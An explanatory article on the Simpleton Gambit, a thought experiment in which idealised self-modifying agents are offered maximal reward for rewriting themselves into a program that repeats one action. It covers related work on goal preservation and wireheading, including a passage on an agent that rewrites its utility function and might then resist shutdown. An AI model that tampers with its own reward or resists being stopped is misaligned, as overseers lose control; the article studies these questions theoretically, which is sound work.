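# The Simpleton Gambit: would a self-modifying agent accept reward for becoming simple?

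## What is the Simpleton Gambit?

The Simpleton Gambit is a thought experiment in the theory of ideal artificial agents. An agent that can rewrite its own program is offered the highest possible reward forever if it turns itself into a program that takes the same action at every step, whatever it observes. The question is whether an agent that cares only about reward should accept, and whether agents with other aims would. Orseau and Ring (2011) devised the gambit in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* to discuss which kinds of agent would change themselves to their own detriment.

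Two versions of the story put a human in the agent's place. In the first, a Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers to make you happy, all-knowing or immortal, whichever you choose, through an operation that leaves you "as intelligent as a stone". In the second, a trusted scientist offers you immortality and infinite bliss in return for a piece of your brain, and you lose much of your intelligence but not all of it. In both, there is a small chance that the operation goes wrong. The formal version is closer to the first story.

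Most people would hesitate to accept the offer, presumably because they want things other than bliss. But each agent in the paper has only one quantity to maximise, and the formal model shows what follows from that alone.

The paper, by Orseau and Ring, opened the proceedings of AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence held at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011) edited the volume, *Artificial General Intelligence*. dblp's *AGI 2011* lists the paper on pages 1 to 10, followed on pages 11 to 20 by a companion, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by the same two people with their names reversed. The reversal has caused some confusion. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* cites "Ring and Orseau (2011)", which is how one would cite the companion, but the gambit comes from the first paper. The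 companion includes a simpleton but not the offer. According to AGI-11's *Prizes* page, the two papers won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for helping to bridge the gap between abstract theory and the building of real systems, which is perhaps a generous description, since nobody could ever run the agents in either paper.

### The agent before it can change itself

The model starts from a standard learning agent. At each time step, the agent outputs an action $a$ from a set $A$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ from a set $O$. The history $h$ is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and $|h|$ is its length. The agent does not know which environment it is in and assumes only that the environment is computable, meaning that some program $q$ would output exactly the observations in the history if given the actions as input. Many programs fit any given history,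 and $Q_h$ is the set of all such programs.

The agent starts with a prior, $\rho$, that gives every program a positive weight. A program that fails to reproduce an observation drops out of $Q_h$, and the remaining programs have total weight $\rho(h)=\sum_{q\in Q_h}\rho(q)$. The probability of seeing $o$ after taking action $a$, written $\rho(o\mid ha)$, is the share of this weight on programs that would output $o$ next.

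To choose its actions, an agent needs a utility function, $u$, as well as predictions. The utility function assigns each history a value between 0 and 1. A horizon function, $w(t,k)$, sets how much weight an agent deciding at step $t$ gives to the utility of a future step $k$. The simplest horizon function gives full weight to every step up to a fixed distance $m$ and none to later steps. Another halves the weight with each further step. The weights must add up to a finite number, since otherwise two endless futures could both have infinite value and the agent could not rank them.

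AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is one case of this scheme. Part of each observation is a reward between 0 and 1, and AIXI's utility is the latest reward. Its prior gives a program of length $|q|$ bits the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can compute a sum over all programs, so AIXI is a theoretical limit rather than a design. Orseau and Ring accept this because only an uncomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. They replace AIXI's utility function with others (reaching a goal, predicting observations, gaining knowledge) to get a family of universal agents.

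Ring and Orseau give the decision rule that the whole family shares in three lines, where $t_h=|h|+1$ is the current step:

$$a_{t_h} := \arg\max_{a\in A} v_{t_h}(ha) \qquad (1)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o\in O}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao) \qquad (2)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a\in A} v_t(ha) \qquad (3)$$

In Equation 1, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Equation 2 defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories that could result, one for each possible observation, weighted by their probabilities. Equation 3 defines the value of a history as the utility at that step, scaled by the horizon function, plus the value of the best action available from there. Because Equations 2 and 3 are defined in terms of each other, the calculation covers every possible future for as long as the horizon function gives the steps any weight.

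Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing a button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is the true environment and 0 if the longer one is. Waiting gives 0.5 in either case. If only the next step counts, pressing has an expected reward of 0.8 and waiting 0.5, so AIXI presses.

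### Why AIXI cannot receive the offer

The max in equation 3 represents the agent's later choices. AIXI plans on the assumption that it will still be AIXI when it makes them, picking the best action by the same $\rho$, $u$ and $w$. This assumption is correct for AIXI because no action in the set $A$ changes the agent. The agent interacts with the environment's program only by sending it actions as input and receiving observations as output.

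Such agents, which exist outside their environment, are "dualistic" in the terms of *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in. AIXI is not computable but considers only computable environments, so it even has to be a different kind of thing from its environment.

This framework can express something close to the gambit. An environment could contain a lever that, once pulled, makes all later actions irrelevant and gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI can represent this environment, and it will pull the lever once it assigns the environment enough weight. But after the pull it is still AIXI, and it still works through all computable worlds at every step even though its choices no longer matter. The gambit requires the agent to lose the ability to choose, and no sequence of actions and observations in the plain model amounts to that.

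### Putting the program into the action

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by splitting the agent into two parts. One is its program, $c$, a piece of text that exists in the world and can therefore change. The other is the executor, $E$, an imaginary device that never changes and instantly runs whatever program it has, even if the computation is infinite. At each step, the executor uses the history and the current program to produce an ordinary action and the program to run at the next step. To stay unchanged, an agent outputs its current program again. The programs have a maximum length, which Orseau and Ring expected to be on the order of tens of kilobytes. If a program never halts or produces invalid output, the executor supplies a default action and keeps the program unchanged.

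*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) later presented the same idea in a tidier form. Each action is a pair made up of a "world action" and the name of the policy that will make the next choice. A policy is a rule leading from histories to actions. Unlike Orseau and Ring's environment, this one never reacts to the name. The paper counts some physical events as self-modification. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy. Ordinary learning does not count. A learner may behave quite differently after a thousand steps than after ten, but if one fixed rule turns its growing history into actions, it has followed a single policy throughout. AIXI, for example, learns constantly but by this standard never modifies itself.

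Once an action can name a new program, equation 3 is no longer safe, because the thing that makes the next choice may not be the thing that is planning now. Orseau and Ring therefore rewrite the value of an action. With $a=\langle a',c\rangle$, where $a'$ is the ordinary action and $c$ the next program, and with $h'=hao$ for the history one step later, the initial program computes

$$v_t(h,\langle a',c\rangle)=\sum_{o\in O}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

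and takes the pair with the highest value. The max has gone. In its place is $c(h')$, which is whatever the new program would actually output on that history, good or bad. That output includes a further program, whose output matters at the step after, and so on down the line. The $\rho$, $u$ and $w$ in the formula remain those of the agent that is choosing now. If the new program would choose badly by the present agent's standards, the sum comes out low and the present agent does not name it.

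Orseau and Ring introduce this machinery in two stages, and the gambit needs the second. In the first stage the agent can rewrite its program but nothing outside the agent can see it. An agent of this kind has little reason to become simple. Suppose the best thing to do really is to take action 0 for ever. The agent can do that as it is, and keep the option of stopping if the rewards dry up. Orseau and Ring argue on these grounds that the agent already does as well as the best program it could switch to, and may never need to modify itself at all. (They call such results "statements" and back them with arguments, since full proofs would have taken much more formalism and space.)

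In the second stage, the environment receives the whole pair, including the program. It can read the program's text as part of the action, but nothing in its reply can alter that text. This change is meant to make the setup more realistic, since real code is stored somewhere in the world, where other parts of the world might inspect it. It also means that an agent can no longer earn the simpleton's reward by merely imitating one, because two agents that take identical ordinary actions can receive different rewards if their programs differ.

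### The offer, stated exactly

The simpleton is a program that ignores the history and, at every step, outputs action 0 and its own text as its successor. The environment cannot write to the program, so nothing in the model can turn the simpleton into anything else.

The gambit is an environment, $q_A$. As long as the program it reads is anything other than the simpleton, $q_A$ gives the agent its normal reward, which averages $\bar r$. Once it reads the simpleton's text, it gives a reward of 1 at every step, starting with its reply to the action that names the simpleton. Utility cannot exceed 1, so no other future can be worth more. For agents that want something other than reward, $q_A$ provides whatever their utility function values.

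The formal version has no famous scientist, message or promise. When Orseau and Ring suppose that the agent "understands the proposal", they mean that $q_A$ holds a large enough share of the weight of all the programs that fit the history. That share represents the agent's trust in the scientist, and the weight on the other programs represents the chance that the operation fails. Some of those programs match $q_A$ on everything so far but give no reward once the simpleton is in place. The agent cannot rule these out by observation before it accepts, because they differ from $q_A$ only in what follows acceptance. If it accepts and is in one of them, it cannot reverse the decision.

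LessWrong's entry describes the reward, the loss of all but a default action, and the danger of accepting by mistake. It omits the environment's access to the agent's code. This matters because, if the environment couldn't read the code, a reward-maximiser could collect whatever action 0 earns without becoming simple, and there would be no gambit.

### Why call it mortality?

An agent that becomes the simpleton stops optimising, though the executor keeps running it at every step and, in $q_A$, the maximum reward keeps arriving. The paper uses the word "mortality" in its title and "demise" in its conclusion. Ring and Orseau explain in the companion paper that an agent is mortal if its code can change so that it can no longer optimise its utility function. Here, a program that compared futures and picked the best is replaced by one that outputs 0. If the rewards stopped, the simpleton would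 do nothing about it, since the part that might have looked for another source no longer exists. Its behaviour is hard to tell from that of a crashed program, for which the executor also supplies a default action and leaves the text unchanged.

The gambit also breaks the usual test for such agents, which compares a learning agent's choices with those of an ideal agent that already knows the true environment and has the same history. The learner passes if the share of steps on which it errs shrinks towards zero, and past mistakes have only a finite effect on its score. Suppose the learner becomes a simpleton at the first step. To share its history, the ideal agent must become one too. Both then take action 0 forever, so they never disagree, and the learner gets a perfect score even though it has destroyed its ability to choose. Orseau and Ring could not find a replacement test free of problems,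 so they used an informal rule instead. Under this rule, the ideal agent takes the same actions but keeps its own program, and every later mistake caused by the learner's self-modification counts against the learner.

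## Which kinds of agent accept the offer?

Orseau and Ring consider the gambit for four universal agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions. One seeks reward, one a goal, one correct predictions and one knowledge. Each has an all-knowing version and a learning version. The all-knowing version uses the true environment's program, $\mu$, to foresee the results of its actions, so it can tell whether an offer is genuine. The learning version has only its prior, $\rho$, and its history, so it has to decide without knowing whether the offer is genuine.

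### The reward-seeker

The reinforcement-learning agent has the same utility function as AIXI, $u(h)=r_{|h|}$, which is the latest reward. Its horizon function is flat, with $w(t,k)=1$ for every step up to $m$ steps ahead and 0 after that. The value of a future is therefore the plain sum of the rewards within the horizon.

Suppose the horizon covers 100 steps and the agent expects an average reward of 0.7 per step if it stays as it is. Refusing is worth 70, and accepting a genuine offer is worth 100. The all-knowing agent accepts exactly when the offer is genuine. The ability to choose counts only through the rewards it brings, and here those are smaller than the rewards for being simple.

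Now let the learner give the offer a probability $p$ of being genuine. Suppose that after a false offer the simpleton still earns 0.2 a step, because action 0 happens to pay a little, and that refusing earns 0.7 a step either way. The agent accepts if

$$100p+20(1-p)>70,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>0.625.$$

The length of the horizon cancels out, so an agent that looks a million steps ahead has the same threshold. The threshold is much lower for an agent with poor prospects. An agent that expects a reward of only 0.3 per step if it stays as it is accepts once $p$ exceeds 0.125.

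Orseau and Ring calculate a more cautious threshold. They assume that accepting earns nothing in any environment except the genuine one, $q_A$, and that refusing earns the full reward of 1 at every step in all the others. Even then the agent accepts if

$$\frac{\rho(q_A)}{\rho(Q_h)}>\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

where the left side is the probability that the offer is genuine and $\bar r$ is the average reward for refusing in $q_A$. With $\bar r=0.7$, the threshold is about 0.77. Above it the agent certainly accepts, and below it the agent may still accept, as it does in the example at anything over 0.625.

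### Can a learner trust the offer enough?

Orseau and Ring say that their condition is "easily satisfied" unless $\bar r$ is close to 1. This depends on how much of the remaining weight $q_A$ can get. Since the agent cannot test the offer before accepting it, the prior sets the odds between $q_A$ and its false look-alikes. Under AIXI's prior, a program that gives the simpleton a reward of 1 forever could easily be the same length as one that gives it 0 forever. If only those two remained, the agent would give each a probability of 0.5 and refuse, because its threshold is 0.7 when a false offer gives no reward.

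An agent can have more reason to accept if the environment has made many promises and kept them all. Such a history is the formal counterpart of the story's trusted scientist. It rules out the short programs that never keep a promise. Any remaining program in which the offer is false needs extra code to make an exception of this one offer. If that code takes two bits, the program in which the offer is genuine has four times the weight of the one in which it is false. The probability that the offer is genuine is then 0.8, which meets even the cautious threshold.

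Orseau and Ring conclude that the reward-seeking learner cannot be optimal in all environments. They imagine an environment that repeats the offer at every step. A learner that never accepts does worse than it could have if the offer is genuine. But if it accepts at some point, the offer may be false, and it will then take action 0 forever while an unmodified agent could still look for reward.

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the gambit warns that an agent which accepts by mistake gets a very low payoff because it can no longer act. This is basically right, although how low the payoff is depends on what the default action earns. But the warning gives the agent no new reason to refuse, because the agent's estimate of the value of accepting already includes the bad outcome. At $p=0.8$, accepting is worth $0.8\times100+0.2\times20=84$, against 70 for refusing. If the agent's probabilities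 are accurate, one in five agents in this position ends up with 20 and, unlike an ordinary learner that loses a bet, can't choose differently next time.

### The goal-seeker

The goal-seeking agent has its goal built into its utility function and does not rely on a reward signal. Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at every other step. The horizon function is $w(t,k)=2^{t-k}$, so success counts as 1 at the current step, 1/2 at the next step, and 1/1,024 ten steps from now. The best possible offer for this agent is to reach its goal immediately.

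Orseau and Ring give the goal-seeking agent an environment in which it can reach its goal only by becoming a simpleton. The all-knowing agent accepts. The learner first tries other ways to reach the goal, and each failure rules out the programs in which that attempt would have worked. Orseau and Ring argue that it accepts once $q_A$ has more than half of the remaining weight. This is the reward-seeker's cautious threshold with $\bar r=0$, since refusing earns nothing in $q_A$.

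A goal-seeker with no other way to reach its goal would accept at much lower odds. If the offer is false, accepting and refusing are both worth 0 to it, so it would refuse only if it had a better chance of reaching the goal some other way. Without one, it would accept an offer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true as readily as one that is almost certainly true. A reward-seeker in the same position would give up 0.7 reward per step by accepting.

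The halving weights can make the agent rash even when it can reach the goal without the offer. Suppose it is certain to reach the goal by its own efforts in ten steps. To the agent, that is worth 1/1,024 as much as immediate success, so it prefers any offer with a greater than 1/1,024 chance of immediate success. With the reward-seeker's flat horizon, it would value success in ten steps as highly as success now, and would turn down any offer that was less than certain to succeed.

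Once a goal-seeking agent has reached its goal, every future is worth 0 to it, including the simpleton's. If the goal was to see a door locked, for example, it makes no difference to the agent whether someone unlocks the door afterwards. Orseau and Ring's agents break ties in lexicographic order, roughly as a dictionary would, so whether the agent turns itself into a simpleton could depend on which program comes first in that order.

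Orseau and Ring claim only that the agent accepts "for some goals", because a suitable $q_A$ may not exist for every goal. For example, if the goal is to receive a hundred observations, the agent will reach it in any environment, so no environment can make reaching it conditional on the agent becoming simple.

### The prediction-seeker

The prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next observation correctly and 0 whenever it doesn't. It predicts the observation that $\rho$ makes most probable:

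$$\hat o=\arg\max_{o\in O}\rho(o\mid h).$$

The prediction-seeking agent has a flat horizon, like the reward-seeker, so its utility is highest when all its predictions are correct. Its version of $q_A$ produces easily predictable observations for a simpleton and highly complex ones for any other program.

It may seem odd that this could be a payment, since a simpleton does not predict anything. The explanation is that the prediction is part of the utility function. Given a history, $u$ works out what $\rho$ would have predicted and compares this with what happened. The agent making the decision uses its own $u$ and $\rho$ to value the future, so it counts every observation that $\rho$ would have got right, even though the program then running makes no predictions at all. (An agent whose utility function itself changes is a different case, which Everitt and colleagues examined.)

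Suppose instead that the running program had to output its prediction. The simpleton would then make the same prediction at every step, but the environment could still reward it by producing the predicted observation forever.

The all-knowing agent accepts at once. It can foresee every observation, but Orseau and Ring score it on the predictions $\rho$ would make, so that they can compare it fairly with the learner. It foresees the mistakes $\rho$ would make on the complex stream and becomes a simpleton to avoid them.

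Orseau and Ring leave open whether the learner accepts. One reason is that it will learn to predict well even if it declines. For an environment with program $q$, Ring and Orseau put the total number of mistakes at roughly $-\log\rho(q)$, because each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining environments. Under AIXI's prior, this means about 1,000 mistakes for a program of 1,000 bits, however long the agent runs. After that, the offer can improve its predictions very little. The offer is worth most at the beginning, when the agent knows too little about its environment to have much reason to believe the offer.

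A false offer does not harm this agent much either. After the change, the utility function still uses $\rho$ to make predictions, and $\rho$ still learns from the history. The agent does lose the ability to steer towards more predictable surroundings. Because it has little to gain or lose, whether it accepts depends on details that the definitions do not settle.

### The knowledge-seeker

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that aims to explore its world completely, without needing rewards from a teacher. In the gambit paper, its utility is $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, or minus the total weight of the programs that still fit its history, so its utility rises as it learns enough to rule programs out. This utility is negative, but adding 1 would bring it into the usual range without changing the agent's choices. The horizon function gives a weight of 1 to the step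 exactly $m$ steps ahead and 0 to all others. One step is enough because $\rho(h)$ reflects everything the agent has learned by then.

This agent can be tempted too, though it looks like the hardest of the four because exploring seems to require trying different things and a simpleton only ever does one. Its information comes from observations, which eliminate programs no matter how the agent chose the preceding action. So an environment can give a simpleton a lot of information through a complex enough stream of observations. In this agent's version of $q_A$, the simpleton sees a highly complex sequence and any other program sees a very simple one.

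Suppose that eight programs of equal weight remain. They all make the same prediction about what the agent will see if it stays as it is, but each predicts a different stream if it becomes a simpleton. The agent learns nothing by refusing, while accepting eliminates seven of the eight programs and leaves an eighth of the weight. Now suppose that one program has 93% of the weight and the other seven have 1% each. Accepting will probably just confirm the leading program, and on average 87% of the weight will remain. To gain much from accepting, the agent must therefore be confident that a simpleton would see something complicated, but unsure what that would be. The reward-seeker does not need to be unsure about what it would see.

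Orseau and Ring argue that both versions of the knowledge-seeker accept. The all-knowing version does so quickly, because it too keeps $\rho$ in its utility function and wants to reduce $\rho(h)$. The learner may hold out for a long time, but meanwhile it learns everything it can without changing itself. Eventually its programs differ substantially only in what they predict a simpleton would see, and it accepts to find out which predictions are right. The offer attracts the knowledge-seeker because it can't be tested beforehand, which makes it risky for the reward-seeker. Even if the offer were false, the knowledge-seeker would learn that by accepting.

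Some knowledge-seeking agents maximise entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their observations are. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such agents from working out which environment they are in. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this in a small grid world where a tile next to the agent's starting position produces random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the tile constantly. Such agents would be easier to reward for becoming simple, because an environment could presumably just give them noise.

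A third agent in the demonstration ignores the tile and explores normally. It values changes in its beliefs about which environment it is in, and pure noise does not change those beliefs. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed this agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* and showed that it also avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Becoming a simpleton in front of a noise source would be such a trap, so this agent should refuse to become one. It might still accept an offer of real information, which is what $q_A$ provides.

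### A utility function that rules the offer out

The Alignment Forum entry says that a utility-maximising agent would accept the gambit because it brings the highest possible utility. This is true if the environment can make the offer, but no environment can make it to agents with certain utility functions. Orseau and Ring's example is the survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if it still has its original code and 0 otherwise. It would have to become a simpleton to get the maximum utility forever, but doing so would reduce its utility to 0. The survival agent never modifies itself in any environment.

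Judging from Orseau and Ring's arguments, whether an agent accepts seems to depend on whether the environment controls something that the agent wants and cannot get for itself. The environment controls rewards completely, which would explain why the reward-seeker accepts. It has little to offer an agent that will learn to predict well anyway, and nothing to offer one that wants only to keep its code. Orseau and Ring's own impression is that "sufficiently complex agents" will accept, while agents with simpler behaviour, such as the survival and prediction agents, are harder to pressure. Yet the reward-seeker has about the simplest utility function of all.

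### Would demanding a proof help?

An agent might try to protect itself by changing its code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that works this way. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the hardware, the software itself, the rewards, the utility function and whatever the machine knows about its environment. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching to a new program now has higher utility than continuing with its current software. Continuing includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply take the first improvement it finds.

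This gives some protection, because the machine finds no proof and stays as it is if the axioms contain too little information about whether the offer is genuine. But the utility in the proof is normally an expected value. If the axioms imply that the reward-seeker's offer has a 90% chance of being genuine, accepting is worth $0.9\times100+0.1\times20=92$, against 70 for refusing. The machine can prove that accepting has the higher expected utility, so it accepts. In the 10% of cases where the offer is not genuine, the proof is still correct, but the machine ends up as a simpleton earning 0.2 a step.

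The Gödel machine's design also does not protect its proof searcher. Schmidhuber allows a rewrite to replace it, and *2006* (2007), a later overview of AI's history and prospects, states that even rewrites that destroy it can be globally optimal. Schmidhuber's example comes close to the gambit. In an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, a short proof can show that the machine should abandon a sophisticated but slow general method and start pressing. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not be prevented from tampering with its own observations either.

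A different utility function would protect the machine more than the proof requirement does. Schmidhuber mentions that the utility could reflect worst-case performance instead of the average. In the example, the worst case is 20 for accepting and 70 for refusing, so a machine with that utility function would refuse. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed rule that lets the machine rewrite itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. Under that rule, a goal-seeker that had already reached its goal could prove that becoming a simpleton was acceptable, since its utility would be 0 either way.

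The need for a proof may even favour simple successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that reason formally about their own future versions. They found that naive approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or stop it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. The second problem arises because, to approve a successor that also acts on proofs, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true, and a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove this about itself. A simpleton does not act on proofs, so to approve one the agent only has to prove what reward the environment will give for action 0.

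## Does judging the future by present goals make an agent refuse?

A reward-seeker that becomes a simpleton gives up having goals, which is hard to reconcile with a well-known argument that rational agents protect their goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, gives a short version. An agent that alters its goals may behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into burning them. An agent is more likely to get what it values now if its future self values the same thing, so AIs "will want to preserve their utility functions".

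Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because a utility function must be physically stored. An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by counting the time for which that copy has the value zero. Such an agent does best by overwriting the copy with zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponent as a deterrent, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

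An agent that judges changes by its present goals won't necessarily refuse the gambit. A simpleton pursues nothing, which seems to be a reason to refuse, but the decision depends on how much the agent values the simpleton's future under its present goals. That value differs between two versions of the gambit.

### An offer that replaces the goals

Orseau and Ring's offer leaves the agent's utility function unchanged. In Heinisch's version, from the 2012 LessWrong post *Universal agents and utility functions*, the agent keeps its utility function if it refuses, but if it accepts, it becomes a simpleton and gets a new utility function that gives the maximum value whatever happens.

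An agent whose utility function may change needs a rule about which function to plan with. Heinisch compares three. Let $k$ be the present step, $m$ the last step the agent looks ahead to, $h_i$ the history up to step $i$, and $u_i$ the utility function the agent will have at that step. The agents then maximise the expected value of these sums:

$$\text{Agent 1: }\sum_{i=k}^{m}u_k(h_i)\qquad \text{Agent 2: }\sum_{i=k}^{m}u_i(h_i)\qquad \text{Agent 3: }\sum_{i=k}^{m}u_m(h_i)$$

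Agent 1 scores every step by the function it has now, and plans as if it will keep using it. Agent 2 scores each step by the function it will have at that step. Agent 3 scores every step by the function it will end up with.

These rules lead to different behaviour even if the agent knows that it will become a contented simpleton at the next step and can't prevent it. Agent 1 may spend its last free step preparing for opportunities that it will never take. Agent 2 does whatever is best for that one step, because every later step will get the maximum score anyway. Agent 3 will later rate any history as perfect, so it has no reason to prefer one action over another.

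Suppose the agents now face a choice, with nine steps remaining after it. Under the present utility function, carrying on is worth 0.6 a step and the simpleton's life is worth 0.1. Agent 2 expects the new function to score each of the simpleton's steps as 1, so it values accepting at 9 and refusing at 5.4.

Agent 2 also has to count the step at which it chooses, which it still scores by the old function. Under Heinisch's condition, it accepts if the loss at that step is smaller than the later gain. Here the gain is 3.6 and the loss at a single step cannot exceed 1, so Agent 2 accepts. With only two steps left, the gain would be 0.8, so an agent that strongly disliked the act of changing could refuse.

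Agent 3 accepts without any such condition, because the new function also scores the step at which it chooses. Agent 1's choice is less clear. It does not foresee that the change will affect its later decisions, so it expects 5.4 either way. Heinisch wrote in the comments that the two futures look very similar to Agent 1, and that its choice depends on whether its utility function places any value on the change itself.

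Heinisch faulted Agent 1 for planning around choices it would not make, and Agent 3 for taking every opportunity of this kind. That left Agent 2, which Heinisch compared to people who sometimes choose bliss over the power to shape their future, especially if they have little to shape. Heinisch invited readers to find flaws in the post.

One commenter answered with a fourth design, Agent 4. Like Agent 1, it scores the future by its present utility function, but it knows that its later self may choose by a different one. It therefore values the simpleton's nine steps at 0.1 each, for a total of 0.9, and refuses because refusing scores 5.4. The commenter explained that Agent 4 cares about satisfying the function it has now, so a future self that satisfies a different function is no use to it.

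Another commenter's small game, whose payoffs aren't limited to the usual scale of 0 to 1, shows why the foresight matters. An agent picks A or B twice. By its original function, the sequence AA is worth 10, AB is worth −1, BA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. Between the two picks, a program swaps the values of AA and AB. Agent 1 picks A, expecting to pick A again. But after the swap it prefers AB, so it picks B, and the result is worth −1 by the original function. Agent 4 predicts this and picks B first, which leads to BB and a value of 1. Agent 2 would pick A and be pleased with the outcome, because AB is worth 10 by then.

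Heinisch first thought Agent 4 was Agent 2 written differently. After some corrections to the formulas, Heinisch agreed that Agent 4 was different and liked it, though it was "not really AIXI anymore".

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues took up the same problem in 2016 in order to formalise Omohundro's argument and find out where it fails. In their model an action can install a new policy or a new utility function. They define three kinds of agent, which give different values to a history $h'$ that follows such an action:

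$$\begin{aligned}\text{hedonistic:}\quad & u_{\text{new}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\\ \text{ignorant:}\quad & u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\\ \text{realistic:}\quad & u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(h')\end{aligned}$$

Here $u_{\text{now}}$ is the planning agent's utility function, and $u_{\text{new}}$ is the one its action installs. $V$ is the value of everything after this step, assuming that either the present policy, $\pi$, or the newly installed one, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, will make the choices. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. In each case the agent averages over the possible observations.

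A hedonistic agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't account for how self-modification will affect its later behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what its modified self will do.

The paper's example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is its reward, which depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent foresees that its later self would have no reason to win at chess, so it leaves the function unchanged.

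These agents largely match Heinisch's. The numbers in the last column are for Heinisch's offer with nine steps left, not counting the step in which the agent chooses.

| How the agent scores a future step | Heinisch | Everitt and colleagues | Accepting against refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present function, assuming its present self will choose | Agent 1 | Ignorant | 5.4 against 5.4 |
| The function in force at that step | Agent 2 | Hedonistic | 9 against 5.4 |
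| The final function | Agent 3 | None | 9 against 5.4 |
| Present function, predicting its modified self | Agent 4 | Realistic | 0.9 against 5.4 |

Agent 2 differs from the hedonistic agent only in how it scores the step at which it chooses. It uses its old function, which is why Heinisch's condition includes a possible loss at that step. The hedonistic agent scores even that step by the function it is installing, so it can never lose anything by switching.

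### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent does best by installing a utility function that is always 1. Every future step then scores 1, so the discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and no policy can beat that because utility never exceeds 1. A hedonistic agent is formally defined as predicting its later actions from its present policy, as an ignorant agent does, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds if it predicts them correctly. They worry most about an agent that rewrites its utility function and then cares only about surviving to enjoy the result, since such an agent could be hard to stop. It might equally not mind being shut down, and they don't settle which would happen.

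Theorem 15 concerns accidental self-modification. If two policies differ only in which successor they name at one point, an ignorant agent gives them the same value, because it calculates value as if the successor never makes a choice. It is therefore indifferent between keeping a good program and installing a broken one, and may do either.

Theorem 16 formalizes Omohundro's argument. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimally by the *original* utility function. The proof starts with a current policy that chooses optimally. If a possible successor would choose worse than the original policy after at least one observation, naming that successor has a lower expected value than naming the original policy, because every observation has nonzero probability in this model. An optimal policy therefore won't name it. The next policy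 is then optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

Everitt and colleagues concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. Their theorem shows that this remains true however many times the agent modifies itself. It covers only situations that can arise from the agent's choices, and a successor might perform very badly in others. The theorem also allows self-modification, so a realistic agent may switch to faster code that behaves in the same way. It could also become a simpleton if action 0 were the best choice in every situation it could still meet.

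Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012. Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions* shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, assuming the agent changes only for a strict improvement. Other optimal policies could still modify themselves. Theorem 16 covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties. Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents, so a designer cannot use it to tell whether an agent is safe from wrecking itself by accident.

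### Why a realistic agent still takes the original offer

Judging the future by present goals, even with accurate foresight, is not enough to make an agent refuse. Everitt and colleagues remark that the value functions in Orseau and Ring's paper are equivalent to their own realistic value functions. Orseau and Ring's reward-seeker is therefore a realistic agent, and it accepts the gambit.

The explanation lies in an assumption of Theorem 16 called modification independence. It has two parts: the agent's utility must not depend on what it does to its own code, and neither must the observations it expects. Orseau and Ring's offer breaks the second part. The environment reads the agent's code and pays it for becoming simple. (Neither paper draws this connection. It follows from comparing their definitions.)

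If the agent's present utility over the same nine steps is instead the reward it receives, refusing gives it 0.6 a step and becoming a simpleton gives it 1. By its unchanged goals, accepting is worth 9 in total and refusing 5.4, so it accepts. The agent made the same comparison when it refused Heinisch's offer, where a simpleton's life was worth only 0.1 a step by its present utility function. Discounting would not reverse either choice, because the better option is better at every step.

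The proof compares naming a bad successor with naming the original policy, and it assumes the environment responds the same way to both. That assumption fails in the gambit, where the agent loses 0.4 per step if it names the original policy instead of the simpleton. The simpleton may therefore be the better program to have, even if it makes worse decisions in every respect.

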